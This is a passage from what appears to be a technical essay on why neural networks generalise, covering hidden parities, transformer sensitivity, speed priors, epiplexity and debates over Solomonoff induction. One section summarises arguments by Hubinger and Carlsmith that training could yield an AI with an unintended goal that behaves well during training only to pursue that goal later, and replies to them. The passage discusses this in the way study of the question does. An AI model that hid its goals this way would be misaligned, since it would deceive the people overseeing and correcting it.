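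Hidden parities become much easier to learn if the training data include intermediate answers. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. Training on the final answer alone was much slower than also training on each line's slope, and with enough images it made no progress. They trained the network that saw only final answers for 20,000 steps and the other for 2,500.

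Kim and Suzuki prove a stronger result for a simple one-layer transformer that writes out a *chain of thought*, intermediate results that it can read back. To find the parity of a subset of eight bits, it computes the parities of four pairs, combines those into two results, and then combines the two into one. If training supplies the correct answer at every step, a single gradient update is enough, because each step only requires finding the right pair, and 30 bits have just 435 pairs. Without the correct earlier answers, the transformer can still learn in a number of updates that grows logarithmically, if training includes extra data for checking its intermediate results.

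But someone has to know the subset to write these intermediate answers, so the theorem explains why worked solutions help a network but not how it could discover a hidden parity from final answers alone.

### Why transformers favour insensitive functions

The parity of all the bits has no hidden subset of bits to find, so its difficulty needs another explanation. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives one for transformers based on *average sensitivity*, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all inputs. For 25 bits, a function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, the majority vote has about 4, and parity has 25.

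A transformer's attention layers take weighted averages over positions, so a single bit of a long input usually has little effect. But flipping any one bit changes the input's parity, which is whether its number of 1s is odd or even. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard spread, can amplify a small difference until it changes the answer. Parity requires more amplification as the input gets longer, unless the weights grow, and the result then becomes very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

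Hahn and Rofin prove that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity, even a tiny random change to its weights changes the output by about 1 in mean square on long enough inputs. The labels are +1 and −1, so always answering 0 would give a squared error of 1. Transformers that compute parity therefore occupy a very small volume of weight space, which helps to explain why random transformers tend to compute insensitive functions. Because a slight inaccuracy in the weights is enough to cause errors on long inputs, a network trained on short strings can fail on longer ones. Shaw and colleagues saw this failure in their networks but suggested a different cause.

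In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the sharpness of the solution rose steadily with length for parity but hardly changed for the majority vote or the first bit. On 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped at the moment the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the truth table of a random function of ten bits. The networks filled in the rest with a less sensitive function than the original, and the fewer examples they had, the less sensitive it was.

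Intermediate steps remove the difficulty here as well. If the transformer writes down the parity so far after each bit, each new parity depends only on the previous one and the next bit. With these steps, solutions stayed flat even for strings of about 300 bits.

The theorem concerns the shape of the loss on very long inputs, not the course of training, and it covers transformers that read the whole input at once. It is not yet known whether models that read from left to right, as most language models do, have the same limits. Low sensitivity also differs from low Kolmogorov complexity. Parity has a very short program but the highest possible sensitivity, so a transformer's "simplicity bias" can work against a very simple rule.

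### When no feasible learner can succeed

Parity is hard for one type of learner, but cryptography gives reason to expect that some short rules are hard for every feasible learner. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose one turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 256 bits plus the length of the generator's program, so Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run, would make few mistakes on it. A feasible predictor that did noticeably better than guessing would distinguish the string from coin tosses, so no such predictor exists. Generators like this exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

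According to *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014), Kearns and Valiant assumed that certain problems are hard, such as breaking RSA encryption, and proved that Boolean formulas, finite automata and constant-depth threshold circuits are then hard to PAC-learn. A threshold gate is a perceptron, so a constant-depth threshold circuit is a neural network with a fixed number of layers. If these assumptions hold, some fairly small networks compute functions that no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn, although a learner with unlimited time would need only a modest number of examples.

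These results don't apply to every generator called pseudorandom, and transformers have learned two kinds that aren't designed for cryptography. A *linear congruential* generator repeatedly multiplies a number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder modulo m. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers learned these generators for m up to 2³². *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) extends this to generators that scramble the result before outputting it. The number of earlier outputs needed for 90% accuracy grew like √m, so quadrupling m doubled it.

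### Adding a cost for running time

K ignores how long a program takes to run, which suggests a repair. Leonid Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

Kt(x) = the minimum over programs p that print x of (length(p) + log₂ t(p)),

where t(p) is the number of steps. A 1,000-bit program that runs for a million steps costs about 1,020 bits. Doubling its running time costs as much as one more bit of code.

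A *speed prior* makes the corresponding change to Solomonoff's mixture. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant closer to Kt:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p))/t(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. Predictions are only slightly worse than Solomonoff's. If a 1,000-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps, its weight in the sum is 2^(−1,000)/n². After a million bits, the log loss is at most 1,000 + 40 bits, so someone who always guesses the more likely bit makes at most 1,040 mistakes, compared with a limit of about 1,000 for Solomonoff induction. For random sources that a fast program can estimate, Filan and colleagues prove that the extra loss depends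 on a term that grows only like log n.

This prior is computable, unlike Solomonoff's M, but their best method takes doubly exponential time, and they prove that no polynomial-time method exists.

Kt also doesn't solve the problem of pseudorandom strings. The generator runs quickly, so its output has low Kt as well as low K. The seed is hard to find, but Kt includes only the time needed to run a program, not the time needed to find it.

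### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead limit the computing time of the observer. Let X be random data, and consider every program P that can both sample from a distribution and calculate its probabilities within T steps. Choose the program P* that minimises

length(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

This is two-part MDL with a time limit. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of X, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The remaining term, the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how random the data look to that observer.

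For the million pseudorandom bits, a trivial program that gives every string the same probability achieves a total of about a million bits. A fast program with a much smaller total would distinguish the string from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues therefore prove that the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity close to a constant, even though only the 256-bit seed is truly random.

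Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers estimate these quantities by training networks. A quick method is the prequential estimate described earlier, the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. A more rigorous method trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network. The sender and receiver both have the student, so encoding each generated token takes only about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. Adding these up gives the length of a code for the trained student, and the code's running time is known. This method takes two to ten times as long as the prequential method, which usually gives a figure several times larger, but the two rank datasets similarly. For both methods, the researchers choose the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description within the computing budget.

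Their main demonstration uses *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits specify one. Networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps:

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low | quickly reaches its final level |
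| 30 | high | low | makes no progress |
| 54 | medium | high | keeps falling slowly |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite colour to its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the pattern has only moved sideways. Rule 30 produces rows that are effectively random for the network. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide in partly predictable ways. Kolmogorov complexity is low for all three rules, so it can't explain these differences.

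A network with limited computing time may even learn something that needs a longer description than the true rule. In another experiment with rule 54, the estimated epiplexity rose as the computing budget increased, probably because the networks were learning more about how the patterns interact. Above a certain budget, a network that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, and the estimate fell abruptly. This network had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly, which requires more computation but has a much shorter description.

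Epiplexity measures how much structure data contains, not how useful that structure is for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final board position first. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict but raised its epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the board-first models were better at judging who was ahead and about equally good at puzzles. Among the datasets they compared, web text had the most epiplexity and small photographs had the least. Over 99% of the information in the photographs counted as random.

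The definition still doesn't fully capture what a learner can find. The result about pseudorandom strings treats the seed as random. If one secret seed, fixed in advance, produced the whole dataset, the best fast program could contain that seed, and the data would count as simple even though nobody could feasibly find the program. A fixed hidden parity has the same problem. The practical estimates err in the opposite direction, because they count any structure that training misses as randomness. Finzi and colleagues mention restricting the definition to models that a given training procedure can reach, which would better describe what networks learn.

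### Simple rules that are wrong

Training can also find a simple rule that fits the data but isn't the one people wanted, which researchers call *shortcut learning*. If every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that uses only the background fits the data perfectly. It will do well on test photographs from the same source, but it will label a cow on a beach as a camel. This failure doesn't contradict the Occam bound or the PAC guarantees, which cover only new examples from the same distribution.

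A few exceptions in the training data may not stop MDL from selecting the background rule. If the background suggests the wrong animal in 1% of 50,000 photographs, correcting the rule's mistakes takes about 4,000 bits. MDL therefore selects a rule that recognises the animals' shapes only if its description is less than about 4,000 bits longer than the background rule's. If there are no exceptions, adding more photographs of the same kind doesn't help. Hahn and Rofin make a similar point that a transformer's bias towards low sensitivity helps only to the extent that real data have that property.

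A dispute about AI systems' goals raises the same issue. Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith have examined arguments that training might produce a system that has an unintended goal and behaves well in training because this helps it pursue that goal later. One argument is that far more goals would lead to this behaviour than would match what the developers intended. Another is that training could settle on a goal that is especially simple to represent, since almost any long-term goal would lead to the same behaviour. A preference for fast computation might make such a system less likely, because the system has to spend time working out how to appear well behaved.

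Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that a similar counting argument would prove that neural networks can't generalise, since most functions that fit the training data fail on other data. They are right that counting possibilities alone doesn't establish what a network will learn, as the no-free-lunch results show. But their reply doesn't refute a version of the argument that weights each possibility by how likely training is to produce it. Hubinger answered along these lines, saying that one should count the programs or weight settings that produce a behaviour rather than the behaviours themselves.

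The theory in this section can't supply those weights. If two systems behave identically on every training example, only the prior and the training process can favour one of them. Under a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, a ten-bit difference in description length would make the shorter system about a thousand times more probable, but changing the universal machine could reverse a difference that small. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some code. Nobody has measured how many bits a goal takes up in a trained network, and, as with parity, training may not find the shorter description.

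## Does Solomonoff induction explain the success of trained models?

Solomonoff induction needs no bias tailored to a particular task, and a large language model handles a wide range of tasks without retraining. Some researchers think trained models succeed because they roughly approximate Solomonoff's mixture of all programs. The most direct evidence comes from networks trained to imitate that mixture.

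### Training on random programs

The mixture's predictions are uncomputable, but one can sample from it, up to a time limit, by feeding random bits to a universal machine and recording what it prints. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict such samples one symbol at a time.

The mixture of Steady, Coin and Alternating shows why this could work. Suppose we pick one of the three at random, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, let it generate a sequence, and repeat this millions of times. Of the sequences that begin with a 1 and then a 0, about 81.9% continue with a 1, which is the mixture's probability for that bit. A network minimises its average log loss by matching such frequencies. If it succeeds, it makes the same predictions as the mixture without being given Bayes' rule or a list of the predictors. The same reasoning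 applies to random programs, but only if the network can represent the mixture and training finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

The programs used a tiny language with seven instructions. Each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The networks were transformers and four kinds of *recurrent* network, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The best known of these is the *LSTM*. Each design came in three sizes, and each network trained on 64 million sequences.

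The researchers also trained separate networks on two simpler sources. In one, the probability of the next bit depended on the last few bits, and the number that mattered varied with the context. The other combined 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. A computable Bayesian mixture predicts the first source as well as possible. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close.

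The ideal predictor for sequences generated by random programs can't be computed, so the researchers set an upper limit on its loss. They took the program behind each sequence, removed its redundant instructions and calculated the limit from the shortened program's probability. Every network had a lower loss than this limit, without seeing the programs. However, the limit may be well above the ideal predictor's loss, because it counts only one program for each sequence, while many others may print the same symbols. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as one would expect from an approximation to Solomonoff induction.

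Transfer to other data was modest. Transformers trained on random programs were slightly more accurate than guessing on the 15 algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the source with varying contexts.

When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed on both of the simpler sources, while the LSTMs performed well on the source with varying contexts. Solomonoff's bound on regret doesn't depend on length, so a transformer that had learned a fully general Bayesian mixture should have performed well too. The training sequences were no longer than 256 symbols, so a procedure that fails after that point fits them as well as one that works at any length, and the architecture determined which one a network learned.

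Most random programs print nothing interesting. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues train one network to predict the output of programs and use a second to write more interesting programs. The second network learns by trial and error to write programs near the limit of what the first can predict. The researchers judge this by how well the updates from a program's output align with the direction in which the first network has recently been learning. The first network never trained on natural data, but its loss on such data fell predictably as the researchers used more computation. It also learned new tasks from examples in its prompt.

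This is better evidence that training on computable patterns prepares a network for real data than the small transfer in the earlier experiment was. It's weaker evidence for Solomonoff induction in particular, because the mix of programs keeps changing to suit the learner, so the learner isn't imitating a fixed mixture in which shorter programs have more weight.

In theoretical papers, Young and Witbrock (2024) describe transformers as approximations of Solomonoff induction, and Wan and Mei (2025) describe large language models as computable approximations to it. How much such a description explains depends on whether there are learners it doesn't fit.

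### Two places where a model learns

A trained network's weights are fixed, but it can still adapt to what it reads because its predictions depend on the whole prompt. Grau-Moya and colleagues compare this kind of learning, not the gradient steps that set the weights, with the Bayesian mixture. In the example with three predictors, after the network reads 10, its predictions favour Alternating, although its weights haven't changed.

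The prior behind this adaptation comes from the training data. If we generated half of the sequences with Alternating instead of Steady, the same network would learn a different mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn from a prompt could be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. But a model trained on books and code acquires a prior suited to books and code. The researchers count this as an advantage over their own networks, since random programs rarely resemble the tasks people care about.

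So even a network that did perfect Bayesian inference within the prompt would leave the original puzzle unsolved. With 17 symbols there are 410 million possible openings of seven symbols, more than six for every training sequence. Beyond the first few symbols, a network often has to predict what follows an opening it has never seen, and the training data alone don't determine its prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues make this point about training on random programs in general, and conclude that the strong results can't be due only to the synthetic data, so the network and its training must already have had a suitable bias.

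Adaptation within the prompt is also less reliable than a small average loss suggests. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors that are close but not equal to a Bayesian mixture. Suppose a task has a weight of about one in a million in the training data, and its sequences start with an opening that hardly any other task produces. A network could assign probability one half to both values of each of the 10,000 bits after that opening and still have a small average loss, if it copied the mixture everywhere else.

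Each of these predictions adds at most one bit to the loss, and only about one sequence in a million reaches them, so they raise the average loss per sequence by at most about 0.01 bits. But if the rare task's sequence is fully predictable, the squared errors on it, counting both values of each bit, sum to 5,000, compared with at most about 14 for the exact mixture.

Li and Teng prove that damage of this kind is nearly the worst possible. If a predictor's average loss is η bits above the mixture's, its total squared error on a task of weight w is at most of the order of

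log(1/w) + η/w.

However, the extra error is at most 0.7η when averaged over tasks in proportion to their weights. A model can therefore score well on a broad set of tests and still fail badly on a rare task, so isolated failures don't refute the claim that it approximates a Bayesian mixture. But a good average doesn't show that the model has the guarantee for every computable source that makes Solomonoff induction attractive.

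### Why past success cannot justify a bias

If the bias in the weights matters, we need a reason to expect it to suit the next problem. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch counting argument also rules out an obvious reason, which is that the bias has suited previous problems.

Suppose we have faced a series of problems, and for each one we eventually learned a complete function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. There are 19¹⁹ such functions, about 2 × 10²⁴. If we number them, the series is itself a function from a problem's position to the number of its answer, so the original count applies to it too. However many problems we have seen, each of the 2 × 10²⁴ possible next answers begins the same number of continuations. If the last hundred answers were straight lines, a learner with no prior preference has no more reason to expect another line than any other function.

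Evolution doesn't remove the need for a prior. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one of these functions. Every day brings one input, and only the creatures that return the right output survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have functions that get those three right. If the first generation contained every function in equal numbers, one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives the fourth day, the same share as on the first. Natural selection here has the same effect as Bayes' rule, so survivors with one function outnumber survivors with another only if they already did in the first generation.

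Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the starting population in real biology was never uniform, because natural processes produce simple computing mechanisms more often than complicated ones. That makes a bias towards simple functions plausible, but this bias is a fact about the world that experience alone could not have justified.

Goldblum and colleagues explained the success of neural networks by a bias toward low complexity that matches the low complexity of real data. Ebtekar and colleagues raise the same difficulty for this explanation. They don't dispute the match, but they ask what the complexity is relative to and why a match found in past datasets should continue.

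### Accessible instead of simple

In their own proposal, they drop absolute simplicity. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they compare a predictor only with methods that are *accessible* to the observer making the predictions. A method is accessible if the observer can obtain it with a short instruction, given everything the observer already has.

How much information someone needs to produce the text of *Hamlet* depends on what they already have. Someone with no other resources needs the whole text. Someone with a decompression program needs only the compressed file, and someone with an internet connection needs only a one-line command to download it. Someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title.

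This gives a reason to prefer f(x) = x to the cubic g. For us, it's easy to write a short program that selects f given only the example that 4 maps to 4. No comparably short program would select g without all three examples, because it would already have to contain information equivalent to the missing ones.

Let q be a record of all the information the observer has, such as the files on a computer and a copy of the web. M_q is Solomonoff's universal prior for a machine that can also read q. If q contains a 17.5-gigabyte language model, a short program can open the file and use it, whereas without q the program would have to include all of the model's 140 billion bits.

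Now compare M_q with a rival predictor whose code is p. Ebtekar and colleagues' Theorem 3 implies that on any data x,

log loss of M_q − log loss of the rival ≤ I_q(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on the universal machine and

I_q(p : x) = log₂ M_pq(x) − log₂ M_q(x).

M_pq is the same predictor with access to both p and q. I_q(p : x) is therefore the number of bits that someone who already has q would save in predicting the data by also reading p, the rival's code. The full theorem subtracts a term for the information in q about the data beyond what p provides.

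The proof has two steps. A machine that can read p can run the rival, so M_p gives x at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives it. Letting that machine read q as well can lower the probability by at most another fixed factor, so M_pq(x) is also at least a fixed fraction of the rival's probability for x. Dividing by M_q(x) and taking logarithms gives the result.

A table of answers illustrates the theorem. Suppose 16 outputs of a function on 19 inputs are unknown, and each was drawn independently and uniformly from 19 values. A predictor with no further information has a total log loss of 16 × log₂ 19, or about 68 bits. A rival predictor with the answers written into its code has zero loss. The 68-bit difference is the amount of information the rival's code contains about the data.

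The older regret limit depended on the length of the rival's program, and Theorem 3 improves on it when much of that program is irrelevant to x. Suppose the program includes a billion random bits for making random choices. These bits raise the older limit by a billion bits, but they raise the limit in Theorem 3 only if they contain information about x.

A second theorem limits how far one could beat M_q by running a program that invents better rivals. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a program of r bits, even a randomised one, can't produce rivals that have on average more than about r bits of information about the data beyond what q provides. A search can find useful information that is already in q, but M_q has access to that too.

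Theorem 3 guarantees that no realistic alternative does much better, but as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. It is also nearly true by definition, since "information about the data" means the bits that p saves in predicting them. A rival that wins by luck therefore counts as having had the information. The definition isn't entirely empty, because the theorem on inventing rivals shows that nobody can count on such luck.

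The theorem also ignores running time. On pseudorandom bits, for example, M_q makes few mistakes, while every feasible learner can only guess. The theorem compares practical methods with a predictor that none of them can match, so it can't by itself explain why a practical method works.

Ebtekar and colleagues think there is evidence that modern systems roughly approximate universal induction, though they list what is still unproved. Wide networks are biased towards functions that narrow networks could compute, but nobody has shown that this bias extends to all short programs, or how it affects training in practice. It's also unclear whether ordinary training minimises the measure that Jacot relates to circuit size. Ebtekar and colleagues call for research on how far successful networks have a nearly universal bias before training on any data.

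### Does the preference for short programs do any work?

Sterkenburg doubts that such a theory could explain much even if researchers filled these gaps. Solomonoff's predictor converges because its mixture gives every computable source a positive weight, a property called dominance. Sterkenburg finds it unclear what the preference for short programs adds.

If we choose the machine's input with a biased coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program made of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35 and one made of ten 0s has a probability of one in ten billion, though both are ten bits long. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin gives exactly the same set of predictors as a fair one. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove a very similar theorem and use it to sample interesting programs 137 times as often without giving up universality. This freedom to change how likely each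 program is counts against the idea that program length is what matters.

Sterkenburg is right about the guarantee of convergence, but a program's length matters more when data is limited. Regret relative to a program of weight w is at most log₂(1/w) bits. There are 2^ℓ programs of ℓ bits and their weights add up to at most 1, so their average weight is at most 2^−ℓ. Every mixture must therefore give most long programs very little weight. But this is true in every programming language, so it gives no reason to favour programs that are short in one particular language, and it doesn't make Occam's razor an explanation.

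Sterkenburg's next objection concerns which language to use. The theory justifies all universal machines equally, so any argument for choosing one must come from outside the theory. Sterkenburg suspects that such an argument would amount to an argument for a particular inductive bias.

The choice of universal machine matters more for networks than for the ideal predictor. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, switching machines raises the ideal predictor's regret limit by about c bits. For an approximate predictor, Li and Teng's bound on the average error contains the term 4ᶜη, so a difference of ten bits allows the effect of the approximation to be about a million times as large. This is only an upper limit, but it makes the invariance theorem much less reassuring for a trained model than for the ideal predictor.

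Ebtekar and colleagues answer that the observer's information determines the choice of language. If a more suitable language is available, q contains an interpreter for it, which a short program can find. This removes much of the arbitrariness when data are plentiful. It doesn't help in choosing between f and g, because the constant c may be larger than the few bits that separate them.

It also makes the explanation depend on what q contains. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q might contain common computing operations for an untrained network, and the training data or the weights for a pretrained one. To predict which functions a network will learn easily, someone has to examine those operations or weights, which is much the same work that Sterkenburg recommends.

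### Is every learner an approximation?

Sterkenburg's most damaging objection is that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, given a suitable choice of universal machine and time limit. This holds even for a predictor A that usually does badly. We can build a universal machine that runs A if the program begins with 0, and otherwise waits a million steps before running the rest of the program normally. With a limit of just under a million steps, A is the only predictor in the mixture. As the limit rises, other programs enter the mixture and it approaches a Solomonoff predictor, so A counts as an early approximation.

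Rohin Shah made the same complaint on LessWrong, saying that the argument would apply to any learning algorithm. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, can also fit any labelling of distinct inputs, prefers some functions to others and usually improves with more data. If those properties make a network an approximation to Solomonoff induction, they make a nearest-neighbour classifier one too, so they can't explain why the network does better on photographs.

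Another complaint from the forum, that gradient descent and Bayesian updating are different algorithms, now looks too broad. Gradient descent produced the transformer that matched the Bayesian mixture on sequences with varying contexts, and once trained, this transformer adapted to each sequence as Bayes' rule requires. The complaint still applies to the weights, since nobody has shown that training updates them this way in large models.

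Sven Neth described a dilemma in 2023, summarised by Sterkenburg, for two standard defences of Solomonoff induction. When critics object that Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable, defenders reply that we can use computable approximations. When critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary, defenders reply that the predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. But two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, even when a computable source generates the data, so defenders who rely on approximations can't also rely on convergence.

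Li and Teng's result sharpens the dilemma. If a predictor's total extra loss relative to the universal mixture stayed below some fixed limit for sequences of any length, its total squared error would be finite for every computable source, so it would converge on every computable sequence. Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor can do this. Therefore the extra loss of any computable predictor, including any neural network, can grow without limit as sequences get longer. A network can stay close to the mixture for a limited length or on a limited class of sources, but anyone who defends the network on that basis has to specify the length or the sources.

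Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real learners fall short of M_q, and they offer it as a baseline for measuring how real systems deviate. They expect a learner with limited resources to build up its bias over time. Their claim is more modest than the claim that networks work because they approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg's construction doesn't refute the modest claim, because it depends on choosing the machine after seeing the learner. If we fix q, the machine and the time limit first, a bad predictor no longer counts as a good approximation.

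Sterkenburg recommends accepting that every learner has a restrictive bias and working out when that bias is appropriate. On this view, Mingard and colleagues' measurements of random networks are interesting as evidence about a bias that resembles one particular compression method, and calling that method a stand-in for the universal prior adds little. This seems the safer reading of the experiments, since patterns with the same Lempel–Ziv score could differ greatly in probability.

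### What would count as evidence

Both sides could test their views by choosing an ordinary programming language before training anything and writing short programs in it for many unrelated tasks. They would then train an untrained network on each task and add up its log loss on each new answer as it learns, as in prequential coding. If the Solomonoff account is right, the total should exceed the true program's loss by no more than the length of that program plus a constant, and the constant should be the same for image labels, arithmetic and text. If every kind of task needs a different constant, the architecture's particular bias is the useful explanation, as Sterkenburg expects.

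Hidden parities are evidence against the simplest version of the account, because they aren't easy for networks to learn even though short programs can compute them. A defender can reply that the comparison should include computing time, but this is reasonable only if the time limit is fixed in advance. Otherwise, the defender could excuse any failure by lowering the limit.

A second test would compare program length with a narrower measure, such as average sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin's experiments support Sterkenburg's view for transformers that answer in one pass, because the sharpness of the solutions depended on sensitivity, not program length. But the difficulty of learning sensitive functions disappeared when the transformers wrote down intermediate results, as Ebtekar and colleagues would hope to see when systems gain access to more general computation.

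A third test is whether transformers, LSTMs and other architectures make increasingly similar predictions on unfamiliar data as they get more computation. If they do, it becomes more plausible that they succeed by approximating a common ideal such as Solomonoff induction. So far, transformers and LSTMs trained on the same sequences of 256 symbols have behaved very differently on sequences of 1,024.

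The test is cleaner for learning within the prompt, where researchers can control the prior. They could include one family of tasks in 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the training sequences and measure the network's errors on it. For an exact mixture, the limit on total error grows only with the logarithm of the family's rarity, so going from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles that part of the limit. In Li and Teng's worst case, the part due to imperfect training can grow a hundredfold over the same range. Errors that grew roughly logarithmically would be good evidence that training had produced something like a Bayesian mixture, but testing whether program length determines its weights would require a separate experiment.
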